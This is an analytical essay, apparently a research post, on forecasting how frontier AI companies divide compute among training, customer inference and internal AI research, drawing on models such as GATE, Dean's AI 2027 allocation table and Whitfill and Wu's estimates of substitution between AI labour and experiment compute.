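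The ratio is the same if the company instead has a fixed amount of compute and wants the most output from it. In another article, Epoch AI derives a formula in which output is proportional to I × Tᵐ, because doubling inference compute allows twice as many copies of the model to run, while more training makes each copy more productive. For a fixed total, this product is largest when T is m times I. With m = 1, a company that doubles its chips can double both T and I and get four times the output, as long as the exchange rate holds.

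### A planner who chooses the split over time

*GATE* contains the same exchange rate within a model of the world economy. It measures what an AI system can do by the training compute that would be enough on its own, adjusted for better algorithms, and allows extra inference to raise that figure:

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here C_T is the compute of the largest training run and ι (iota) is the factor by which the system can increase its inference on a task. In the paper's example, C_T is 10³⁰ FLOP, ι is 100 and m is 2. The square root of 100 is 10, so the system can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run of 10³¹ FLOP. Each of those harder tasks can take up to 100 times the minimum inference, but easier tasks need no more inference than before.

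By default, m is 2, with a range from 1 to 4, and the maximum ι is 100,000. With these defaults, inference can substitute for a training run up to about 316 times larger. More inference can't automate a task that would need an even larger run.

An imaginary planner divides compute each year between training and running AI workers. The planner also divides the world's output between consumption and investment in new chips, other capital and research. The planner aims to maximise the value of consumption over many decades, giving less weight to later consumption.

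If only the exchange rate mattered, the default settings would put two thirds of compute into training, and even m = 4 would put in only 80%. The 90% that Kumar and Manning cite from *GATE* would need an m of 9, well outside the model's range, so other parts of the model must raise the training share.

Training can enable AI to do tasks that extra inference compute cannot. This is especially valuable because the model treats tasks as complements. Once AI does some tasks very cheaply, the remaining ones limit output, and more copies of the same AI workers add little. Each year's training compute also adds to C_T, which never depreciates, while inference compute is used up within the year, so a planner who cares about later decades has a reason to train early.

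The starting values probably matter too. The default for the largest training run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while 10²⁸ FLOP a year is available for running AI systems. Moving just a tenth of that to training for one year would make the largest run about 21 times bigger. No company could improve its model that much by giving up so little inference compute, so a very high training share in the early years may reflect these defaults more than real incentives.

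Two features instead push the training share down. Once the largest run is big enough for a task, further training does not reduce the inference that task needs, so the effective exchange rate for that task is zero. When the largest run reaches the level at which AI can do every task at minimum cost, by default 10^36.5 FLOP, the planner has no reason to train any further. The training share in *GATE* therefore changes over time, and it can start above the m-to-1 ratio but must eventually fall below it. A forecaster who takes a single value from *GATE* also has to say which year it comes from.

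### What happens when the premises fail

Erdil thinks his conclusion is most likely to fail because the known methods for trading training against inference reach their limits. If m is 1 and the use of a model grows 100-fold, the cheapest response is to spend ten times as much on training. Each answer then becomes ten times cheaper, so inference spending also grows tenfold and the split stays even. But if the company has already made its model as small as it can without losing quality, training spending stays the same and inference spending grows 100-fold, to 99% of the total. This could happen fairly soon for a widely used model, since longer training and pruning each reduce inference costs by a factor of only five to ten. The opposite limit raises the training share, because a company that wants to do a very hard task a few times may find that no amount of inference makes up for a smaller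 training run.

The derivation also takes demand as given. If people use a model more only because it gets cheaper, the split does not change at first, because m to 1 is the cheapest way to provide any amount of service. The extra use moves the split towards inference later, when the company runs out of ways to save. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect use to grow this way and compare it to the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of coal increased the total amount burned.

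Demand that responds to quality raises the training share. Suppose 1% more training attracts d% more use at the same price, and let R be revenue. The extra training now saves m% of inference and also brings in d% more of the margin between revenue and inference cost, so the most profitable amount is

T = m × I + d × (R − I)

If m = 1, d = 0.5 and revenue is twice the cost of inference, training should be 1.5 times inference, or 60% of the total instead of 50%.

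Rivalry strengthens this effect, because a better model also takes customers from competitors, which makes d larger for each company than for the industry. A price war weakens it by shrinking the margin. Duplicated training runs need not change the shares. If four equal companies divide a market and m is 1, each spends half as much on both training and inference as a single company serving everyone would. The industry spends twice as much in total, but still divides it equally between the two. If each company needs a minimum training run to compete, however, more companies mean a larger training share. *GATE* leaves out all of these effects because its planner trains one model for the whole world.

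Chips designed for a single use affect shares of FLOP more than shares of money, because the m-to-1 ratio applies to spending when prices differ. If special inference chips halve the price of an inference FLOP, a company with m = 1 should still spend half its money on each use, but only a third of its FLOP will go to training. Two complications that Erdil sets aside also affect shares of FLOP more than shares of money. Inference happens later than training, when compute is cheaper, which raises its share of FLOP. Limits on memory bandwidth lower that share by making inference more expensive. Specialised chips also make the split slower to adjust, because a company that ordered too many inference chips cannot easily use them for pre-training. It can use some of them to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, which would count as training.

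A company may also replace a model earlier than it planned. If it spends 100 units on training and expects to spend 100 on a year of inference, but retires the model after six months, training makes up two thirds of the total. Falling costs make early replacement more likely. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5–10 each year, so a year-old model may be far too expensive to keep running. If the company expects the model to have a short life, it trains a cheaper one from the start, and the split returns to m to 1.

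Even without surprises, the split in a given year differs from the split over a model's life, because a growing company pays for its next model while still serving customers with the current one. If m is 1 and each year's model costs three times as much as the last, the company spends 3 units on training for every 1 on inference, a training share of 75%. If growth slows to 1.5 times, the share falls to 60%, and with no growth it is 50%. OpenAI's compute spending more than doubled in 2025, but only about half of it went to development. If all development counts as training, this is consistent with an m well under 1, or with a company that had already run out of cheap ways to save on inference.

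## Forecasting the inference share from demand

The cost-minimising split takes the demand for AI services as given. A forecaster can also estimate that demand, work out how many chips a company needs to meet it, and compare the result with the number of chips the company has. The calculation is

chips = users × tokens per user per second × FLOP per token ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

This gives the average number of chips at work. A company that wants to avoid delays at busy times needs more.

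### Dean's estimate for 2024

Dean runs this calculation backwards for OpenAI in 2024. He assumes that the 75,000 H100s serving customers ran at 10% utilisation, so they performed about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ over the year. He equates this with about 800 trillion tokens, or roughly 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, this fits a model that uses 150 billion parameters for each token.

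Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day supports this estimate only after several adjustments. Dean assumes that output tripled by mid-2024, to about 400 billion tokens a day, and then quadrupled as OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models. He puts the year's average at about 1 trillion output tokens a day and adds the same number of input tokens.

Dean's method assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens, which is a weak point. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. At that ratio, 1 trillion output tokens would come with 7.5 trillion input tokens, and Dean's method would give an estimate of about 320,000 H100s, more than OpenAI rented for all purposes. The true requirement would be lower, because chips process input in parallel, which is more efficient than producing output. ChatGPT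 users may also write shorter prompts than developers do.

The result is just as sensitive to utilisation. At 5%, the low end of the range that Denain and Wu use for reinforcement learning, Dean's tokens would take 150,000 H100s, or 60% of the 250,000 that OpenAI rented on average. At 20%, the high end, they would take 37,500, or 15%.

### Agents and the cost of a token

Tokens per user have become the hardest term to forecast because AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* that the software company Box's first AI product used 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per task, while its latest agents may use 1 to 5 million. In the same article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimates that 10 to 20 million people use agents.

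A small group of heavy users can account for most of the tokens a service processes. In a hypothetical service with a billion users, 20 million use agents and consume 100 times as many tokens each as the others. Those 20 million account for about two thirds of all tokens. If another 80 million users switch to agents, the total grows to about 3.7 times its original size with no new users.

Suppose that agents increase the number of tokens tenfold while the cost per token falls fivefold. If the whole fall comes from fewer FLOP per token or better utilisation, Dean's 75,000 chips become 150,000. The effect on the inference share depends on how many chips the company has by then:

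new share = old share × growth in tokens ÷ (reduction in chip time per token × growth in total chips)

With 250,000 chips, the inference share doubles from 30% to 60%. With 1 million, Dean's estimate for the leading company in 2025, it halves to 15%. The inference share can therefore shrink even if demand grows rapidly, as forecast.

Any part of the fall in cost that comes from cheaper chips saves the company money but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Dean expects the price of a FLOP to fall by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that accounts for part of the fivefold fall, chip time per token falls only 3.6-fold, and the company needs 210,000 chips instead of 150,000.

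Agents' token counts also overstate how much computation they need. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents on OpenRouter used about five times as many tokens as people did in August 2026, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. The chips had already processed this text and kept the results in memory. If cached tokens cost nothing, an 85% share would by itself reduce the average cost of a token by a factor of 6.7. The actual reduction would be smaller because cached tokens take up scarce memory. A forecaster who starts with a fivefold fall in average cost may therefore have already included caching, in which case a separate discount would count it twice.

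Dean forecasts that external deployment will fall from 33% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027. He bases the later shares on how he expects the company to behave, delaying releases and prioritizing its own research, rather than on token counts. The number of chips serving customers still rises from 75,000 to about 2 million, which he considers roughly proportional to revenue growth.

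### Is demand outgrowing capacity?

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. They imagine that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

A chip serves a request in two stages. It first processes the input and stores intermediate results for each token, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic. It then writes the output one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters and the stored results at every step. Operators can run the two stages for different requests at once, so the total time is roughly the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time.

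For requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving B users at once needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for memory access. Serving more users spreads the time spent reading the parameters over more requests until B reaches about 870. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer than memory access, so adding users slows everyone's answers without increasing the rack's total output.

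Real systems fall short of this. Emberson and Sevilla fitted their model to 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model and found 65% efficiency for arithmetic and 30% for memory bandwidth. The correction reduces their estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. Their estimate for all the chips together falls by a factor of forty as inputs get longer, from 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs to 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

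One estimate of potential demand starts with software engineers, who use AI more heavily than most people. There are about 30 million in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which implies about 14 million daily users. Token use at Meta suggests about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, and a reported spending limit at Apple would buy each employee about 25 million per day from Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million daily users matched the Meta figure, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second. At the Apple figure, they would need about 4 billion. Existing chips could meet this demand at medium input lengths but perhaps not at the longest.

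The argument for a coming shortage relies mostly on growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, grows about tenfold. But companies served all of these tokens, so capacity must have been sufficient. For tokens to grow tenfold on 3.4 times the capacity, providers must have used about a third as much capacity per token, filled idle chips or taken chips from other work. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that smaller and more efficient models probably made much of the growth possible. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much efficiency has to improve than of unmet demand.

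Google's token growth also looks slower in its own figures. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* collects the company's monthly counts, which rose 6.7-fold, from over 480 trillion tokens in May 2025 to over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The count doubled in the first two months, then grew at an annual rate of only about fourfold from July 2025.

Capacity for agents has grown faster than the May estimate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold figure. According to the report, the measure assumes 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens per request. These assumptions are more realistic for agents than Emberson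 and Sevilla's calculation, which treats each request as a single turn.

A given amount of peak compute could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agent requests as a year earlier, so a forecaster who assumes a constant number of requests per H100e will overstate the future inference share. The gain may not repeat, because Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agentic capacity of the H200, while Epoch AI expects the next generation to improve on the GB300 by only a factor of 2.2. These capacities are also calculated, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of its calculated capacity.

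There was probably a compute shortage in 2026, and the best evidence for it is how companies treated their customers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while its coding assistant reached four million weekly developers.

### What scarcity does to the split

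Closing Sora frees chips for other customers and need not change the share that goes to external inference. Taking chips from research does change it, and scarcity makes this tempting. From the figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $1.14 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. If the company could have sold more capacity at the same price, each dollar of compute it kept for research in 2026 cost it nearly $7 in revenue. (The real figure would be lower, since Anthropic pays fees to its sales partners and a larger supply would probably push prices down.)

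High prices also push the other way, because they pay for research compute. The share of spending that goes to serving paying customers can be written as

inference share = 1 ÷ (revenue per dollar of inference × compute spending per dollar of revenue)

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.14 in revenue per dollar of inference and spent $2.01 on compute per dollar of revenue, which puts inference at 1 ÷ (1.14 × 2.01), or 44%, of its compute spending. A year later the two figures were $6.84 and $0.55, which give a share of 27%. If Anthropic had still been spending $2.01 on compute per dollar of revenue, the share would have fallen to 7%.

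A price war would reverse this. If competition halved Anthropic's prices, customers used the same number of tokens, and the company still spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, paying customers would account for 53% of its compute. Forecasting the split therefore requires forecasts of token use, prices, and how much investors will let the company spend beyond its revenue.

In the short run, how Anthropic divides its compute depends more on its earlier orders than on its preferences. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to ration customers' access if demand is higher than expected and has spare chips if demand is lower. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility of spare chips. Revenue grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, to $11.6 billion, but only 1.4-fold in the next quarter. If demand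 for Anthropic's products is close to saturation, the chips it has ordered could go to research because customers don't need them.

A company also can't reassign every chip that runs its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud partner sells access to a developer's models, the developer may not control the chips used. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute, while Anthropic pays for it. The same kind of customer request can therefore raise Anthropic's inference share but not OpenAI's.

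### Inference at deployment and inside training

Much of the growth in tokens comes from models that reason for longer, which can raise either the inference share or the training share. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord distinguishes between extra inference when customers use a finished model and extra inference during training, when the company uses long reasoning to produce better training data or a better model.

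He writes the lifetime compute of a model approximately as

C = N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions customers ask and I the number of tokens per answer. With 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, deployment overtakes pre-training after 10 billion questions. Allowing for the threefold cost of a training token raises the threshold to 30 billion questions, which a billion people asking one question a day would reach in a month.

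The table shows what happens to an imaginary company that starts with 40 units of compute for pre-training, 10 for rollouts and 50 for external inference, if the number of questions stays the same.

| What grows tenfold | Training | External inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Tokens per answer | 50 | 500 | 91% |
| Rollouts during training | 140 | 50 | 26% |
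| Pre-training compute | 432 | 158 | 27% |

In the last row, the company follows the Chinchilla rule and divides the increase equally between parameters and data. The model becomes about 3.2 times larger, so every rollout and answer takes 3.2 times as much compute. In the second row, the company needs 5.5 times as much compute in total. If it cannot get the chips, it has to answer fewer questions, charge more for long answers, or reserve long reasoning for hard problems. The last option makes the average increase much smaller than the increase on the hardest tasks.

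Inference during training can also reduce inference at deployment. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, chose its moves by searching thousands of positions, and its developers repeatedly trained its neural network to predict the results of that search. By the end of training, the network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. Training had given the network some of the benefit of search, but far from all of it. If language models can learn from their own long reasoning in the same way, a company could use more compute for rollouts during training and then give customers shorter answers. Halving the length of answers in the third row of the table would reduce the inference share from 26% to 15%.

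Even if demand for inference chips rises as forecast, the share of compute that serves customers may not rise, because AI companies also use these chips for training rollouts and for their own AI researchers.

### When does inference overtake training?

Published estimates of when inference overtakes training differ by eight years. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts inference equal to training in 2024 and ahead of it in 2025. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) forecasts that inference will pass training by 2033. Both firms sell market research, and their public summaries explain little of the method behind their results.

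| Source | What it counts | Inference and training |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum Group | Dollars spent on managed AI platforms | $23.1 billion against $16.3 billion in 2025; 71.7% inference by 2030 |
| ABI Research | Gigawatts used by external cloud workloads | Inference ahead by 2033; over 45 GW against over 35 GW in 2035 |

Dollar figures include the seller's margin, but gigawatt figures don't. If providers charge twice as much for a unit of inference capacity as for a unit of training capacity, Futurum's 59% inference share of dollars in 2025 would correspond to 41% of capacity.

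Margins probably do not explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. Futurum forecasts 2.5 times as much spending on inference as on training by 2030. For training to still use more capacity, as ABI expects, inference would have to cost customers more than 2.5 times as much per unit of capacity. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in what the forecasts cover. Futurum's market for managed platforms probably leaves out much of the training that AI companies run on rented clusters. ABI's category of external cloud workloads appears to include that training but omit services that companies such as Google run on their own chips.

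Futurum's totals also look small compared with the AI companies' accounts. It puts all managed inference in 2025 at $23.1 billion, while Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Futurum expects managed inference to grow about 36% a year, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. Neither commercial forecast is a good basis for estimating how a frontier company splits its compute.

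Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is a better starting point because it sets out its reasoning. It estimates that inference takes 60–80% of compute, based on reported spending and energy use at large AI developers. It projects that training and inference will each grow 4–5-fold a year, which would keep the split roughly constant. Its main reason for projecting similar growth is the cost-minimising argument.

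The 60–80% range is too high for the frontier companies whose accounts are now available. Epoch AI itself puts OpenAI's 2025 inference share at about half, and Anthropic's was at most 34% in the first half of 2026, even with free users included. The range may suit a company like Google better, because it serves AI in products with billions of users.

The growth rates also conflict with the supply of chips. *AI in 2030* projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as either training or inference. Epoch AI argues that training runs have room to grow because a single frontier run occupies only about 2.5% of installed capacity. Inference has much less room. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grows twice as fast as the total, their share will double each year and reach 80–120% by 2027. Well before 2030,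 either chip production has to accelerate or training, inference or both have to grow more slowly than Epoch AI expects.

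## Forecasting the compute that goes to AI research

A forecaster can estimate customers' compute needs from their usage, but a company's own research has no outside demand to measure. The company decides how many AI systems to assign to research and how many test runs to allow them. The AI systems and the test runs compete for the same chips, and forecasts differ mainly on whether more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

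### The path in AI 2027

Dean's table for the leading company in the AI 2027 scenario is the most detailed published projection, but he offers it only as a best guess.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
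| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| External inference | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The compute split changes little before 2027. By the end of that year, training's share has fallen by 20 percentage points and customers' share by 15, and 29 of those 35 points have gone to experiments. The timing comes from the scenario, in which the company has superhuman AI programmers in the first quarter of 2027 and superhuman AI researchers in the third. A forecaster who expects such systems much later has no reason to use the 2027 columns.

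Dean expects training runs to stay near 40% while the company is still pre-training larger models. In his forecast, the company starts no large pre-training runs in 2027 and keeps improving its 2026 model instead, so post-training grows from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 95% in 2027. Synthetic data grows along with post-training, though Dean writes that synthetic data reaches about 30% in 2027 and the table never shows it above 27%.

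The share of compute for experiments grows because AI systems do more of the research, which leaves experiment compute as the bottleneck. The share for research automation grows at first, as staff run more copies of better models and let each one work for longer. It stops growing at 6% because any more would produce more research labour than the experiments could use. The share for external inference shrinks because the company delays the release of its best models and uses them on its own research.

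For monitoring, Dean assumes that a model needing a tenth as much compute to run checks half of all tokens. He therefore adds the shares for external inference and research automation and divides by 20. This gives 1.7% for 2024, close to the 2% in the table, but only about 1% for late 2027, where the table has 4%. The monitoring share should have fallen, unless he also expects the company to monitor much more closely.

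The company has 60 times as much compute in late 2027 as in 2024. Training runs get 30 times as much, even though their share halves, and experiments get about 500 times as much.

Dean's starting point for experiments may be too low. Epoch AI's figures suggest that about 64% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to things other than final training runs and inference. Dean allots synthetic data, experiments and research automation a combined 25% of compute in 2024 and 63% in late 2027. The two estimates use different units and categories, but OpenAI may already have had a split broadly like the one Dean expects superhuman AI to bring about.

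### Labour and experiments

Research takes labour, to come up with ideas, write code and interpret results, and it takes experiments, to find out which ideas work. A production function describes how much output a given amount of each input yields. The simplest one gives each input a fixed weight:

R = L^a × E^(1−a)

Here R is research output, L the labour of AI systems, E the experiment compute and a the weight of labour. Increasing labour by 1% raises output by about a%. By the same reasoning as for training and inference, a company gets the most research from a fixed budget when it spends a fraction a on AI labour and 1 − a on experiments. Dean's 35% for experiments and 6% for research automation therefore imply a weight of about 0.85 for experiments and 0.15 for labour.

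In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same link between spending and weights. They add that a company's spending shows what it believes each input is worth, even if it misjudges the best split.

With weights of 0.85 for experiments and 0.15 for AI labour, doubling the experiments raises research output by 80%, while doubling AI labour raises it by 11%. The best split puts 15% of this budget into labour, but a company that spent 25% would lose only about 3% of its output.

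The function leaves out human researchers because paying them uses no compute, but they still affect the forecast. When AI takes over some of their work, the company can move money from salaries to inference, so it can automate more research without cutting experiments.

Fixed weights also fix the spending ratio, however cheap AI labour becomes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general function that allows the ratio to change:

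R = [a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The new term σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, the company uses about σ% more labour for each unit of experiment compute. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case having plenty of one makes the other more valuable. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the simpler one.

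Spending is price times quantity, so a fall in the relative price of labour changes the spending ratio as follows:

new ratio of labour to experiments = old ratio × (factor by which labour gets cheaper)^(σ−1)

If AI labour becomes ten times cheaper and σ is 0.5, spending on labour relative to experiments falls about 3.2-fold. If σ is 2, it rises tenfold. The table applies this calculation to the 41% of compute that Dean gives to the two uses in late 2027. Its top and bottom rows use the two values of σ that Whitfill and Wu estimated.

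| σ | Research automation | Experiments | Amount of AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 40.3% | 1.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 38.9% | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 6.0% | 35.0% | 10 times |
| 2 | 25.9% | 15.1% | 43 times |
| 2.58 | 35.5% | 5.5% | 59 times |

With the same fall in price, research automation could get anywhere from under 1% to over a third of the company's compute. The table keeps research's total share fixed at 41%, but a company that could replace experiments with cheap labour would probably increase that share too.

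AI labour becomes cheaper relative to experiments when a model needs fewer FLOP per token or does better work with each token. Cheaper chips don't change this ratio, because they reduce both costs by the same proportion.

Dean does not state a value of σ, but his 2027 columns imply one below 1. Research automation stays at 6% of compute while experiments grow from 14% to 35%, so the ratio of compute for AI labour to compute for experiments falls 2.5-fold. If the compute needed for a given amount of AI labour falls tenfold over those months, σ is about 0.6. If it falls a hundredfold, σ is about 0.8.

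Before 2027 Dean's ratio moves the other way, from 1:4 in 2024 to 2:3 in 2026. No single σ can produce both movements if AI labour gets steadily cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) suggests an explanation. It models research as a large number of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Better technology lets AI do more research per unit of compute and take over some of the human tasks. Taking over tasks tends to raise AI's share of research spending, while getting cheaper at the tasks it already does lowers that share. On this explanation, AI in Dean's path would take over many tasks up to 2026 and after that mainly get cheaper at them. The model can't be used to check his 35:6 ratio, because it covers only the replacement of human labour and leaves the division of compute among research uses to later work.

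### Can labour replace experiments?

There are plausible arguments for and against the view that labour can substitute for compute in AI research. More labour can produce better ideas, more careful experimental design and small test runs that help identify which large ones are worth doing. But researchers eventually have to test an idea at close to full scale, and more thought doesn't reduce the compute that run needs.

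Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are substitutes. The regression is

ln(research compute ÷ employees) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

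and its slope is the estimate of σ. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, it comes to 2.58.

Their alternative version measures experiments by number instead of by compute. As frontier models grow, a test run near the frontier needs more compute, so the number of such runs is

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale is reliable, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

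The two results differ because they measure the price of compute differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A unit of compute got cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure the growing share suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. Near-frontier experiments got more expensive, however, and if their price is used instead, the same growth suggests complements.

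The estimate of zero deserves very little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they took OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024, one dollar of research compute for every three of training compute, and applied it to every company in every year. In the alternative version, this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at x ÷ 3 throughout. The estimate depends on variation in that number, but the data contain none. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could therefore be badly wrong.

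The estimate of 2.58 is also not very secure. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be 1 or less. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main one, but at 0.89 the share of AI labour falls as that labour gets cheaper, instead of rising. All the estimates also concern human staff, because the paper assumes that AI did no research before 2025. AI researchers that can run as thousands of copies at once may combine with experiments quite differently than humans do.

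Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone knows the right form of the production function. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Until a company runs such an experiment or survey, a forecaster has good reason to try values of σ above and below 1, even though they move the shares in opposite directions.

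The same number affects how far AI research can accelerate without more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on two further terms. One is φ, which measures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The other is λ, which measures how much extra research effort adds once researchers start duplicating one another's work. If AI can do everything that human researchers do, explosive progress requires

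- φ > 1, if σ is below 1
- φ + (weight of labour) × λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1
- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1

Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8. With substitutes, the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and progress explodes. With fixed weights and a labour weight of 0.15, the sum is 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.52, and progress slows down. With complements, experiments cap research effort, so progress explodes only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI.

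### What the takeoff models assume

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) is an early formal model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, larger training runs let AI do more tasks, and AI then contributes to research on chips and algorithms. Davidson wrote it before coding agents were in wide use.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since built a model that separates coding from research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the model, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from them.

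In AI 2027, AI research progresses ten times as fast in the second quarter of 2027 as it would without AI help. If progress is proportional to research output and AI labour has a weight of 0.15, a tenfold gain from labour alone would take about 4.6 million times as much labour, so most of the gain has to come from taste, meaning better choices about what to test.

Better research taste affects the allocation differently from cheaper labour. If it multiplies the output of any combination of labour and experiments, the best ratio between them stays the same. But the company gets more from every chip it gives to research, so it has a reason to move chips there from serving customers and training runs.

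MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, forecast AI research effort from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. If human effort grows by close to 5%, AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They expect this growth to continue after AI matches human abilities, so that total research effort suddenly grows far faster than before.

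Growth of 25-fold in AI labour does not translate directly into growth in research compute. Suppose a company's chips grow 3.4-fold a year, Dean's figure for the leading company, and a constant share of them runs AI researchers. The labour from each chip then has to grow about 7.4-fold for total labour to grow 25-fold. But if the same labour needs that much less compute, the company has a reason to change the share. If the company starts with 6% of its chips on AI labour and 35% on experiments, an elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) of 0.5 would reduce the growth in AI labour from 25-fold to about 10-fold, and a σ of 2 would increase it to about 95-fold.

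Research output would also grow much more slowly than research labour if experiments did not keep up. With a weight of 0.15 on labour, 25 times as much AI labour would raise output by only about 60%.

### Work, agents and compute in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

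Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* No standard method exists for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

An AI agent's share of research work can be much larger than its share of research compute. For example, suppose an agent writes a million tokens using a model with 100 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token and 10% utilisation, this takes a little over half an hour on one H100. If the agent then starts a test run on 100 H100s for ten hours, it has led all of the work, but running it took less than 0.1% of the compute. Even if reading its instructions and files took ten times as much compute as writing, its share would be below 1%.

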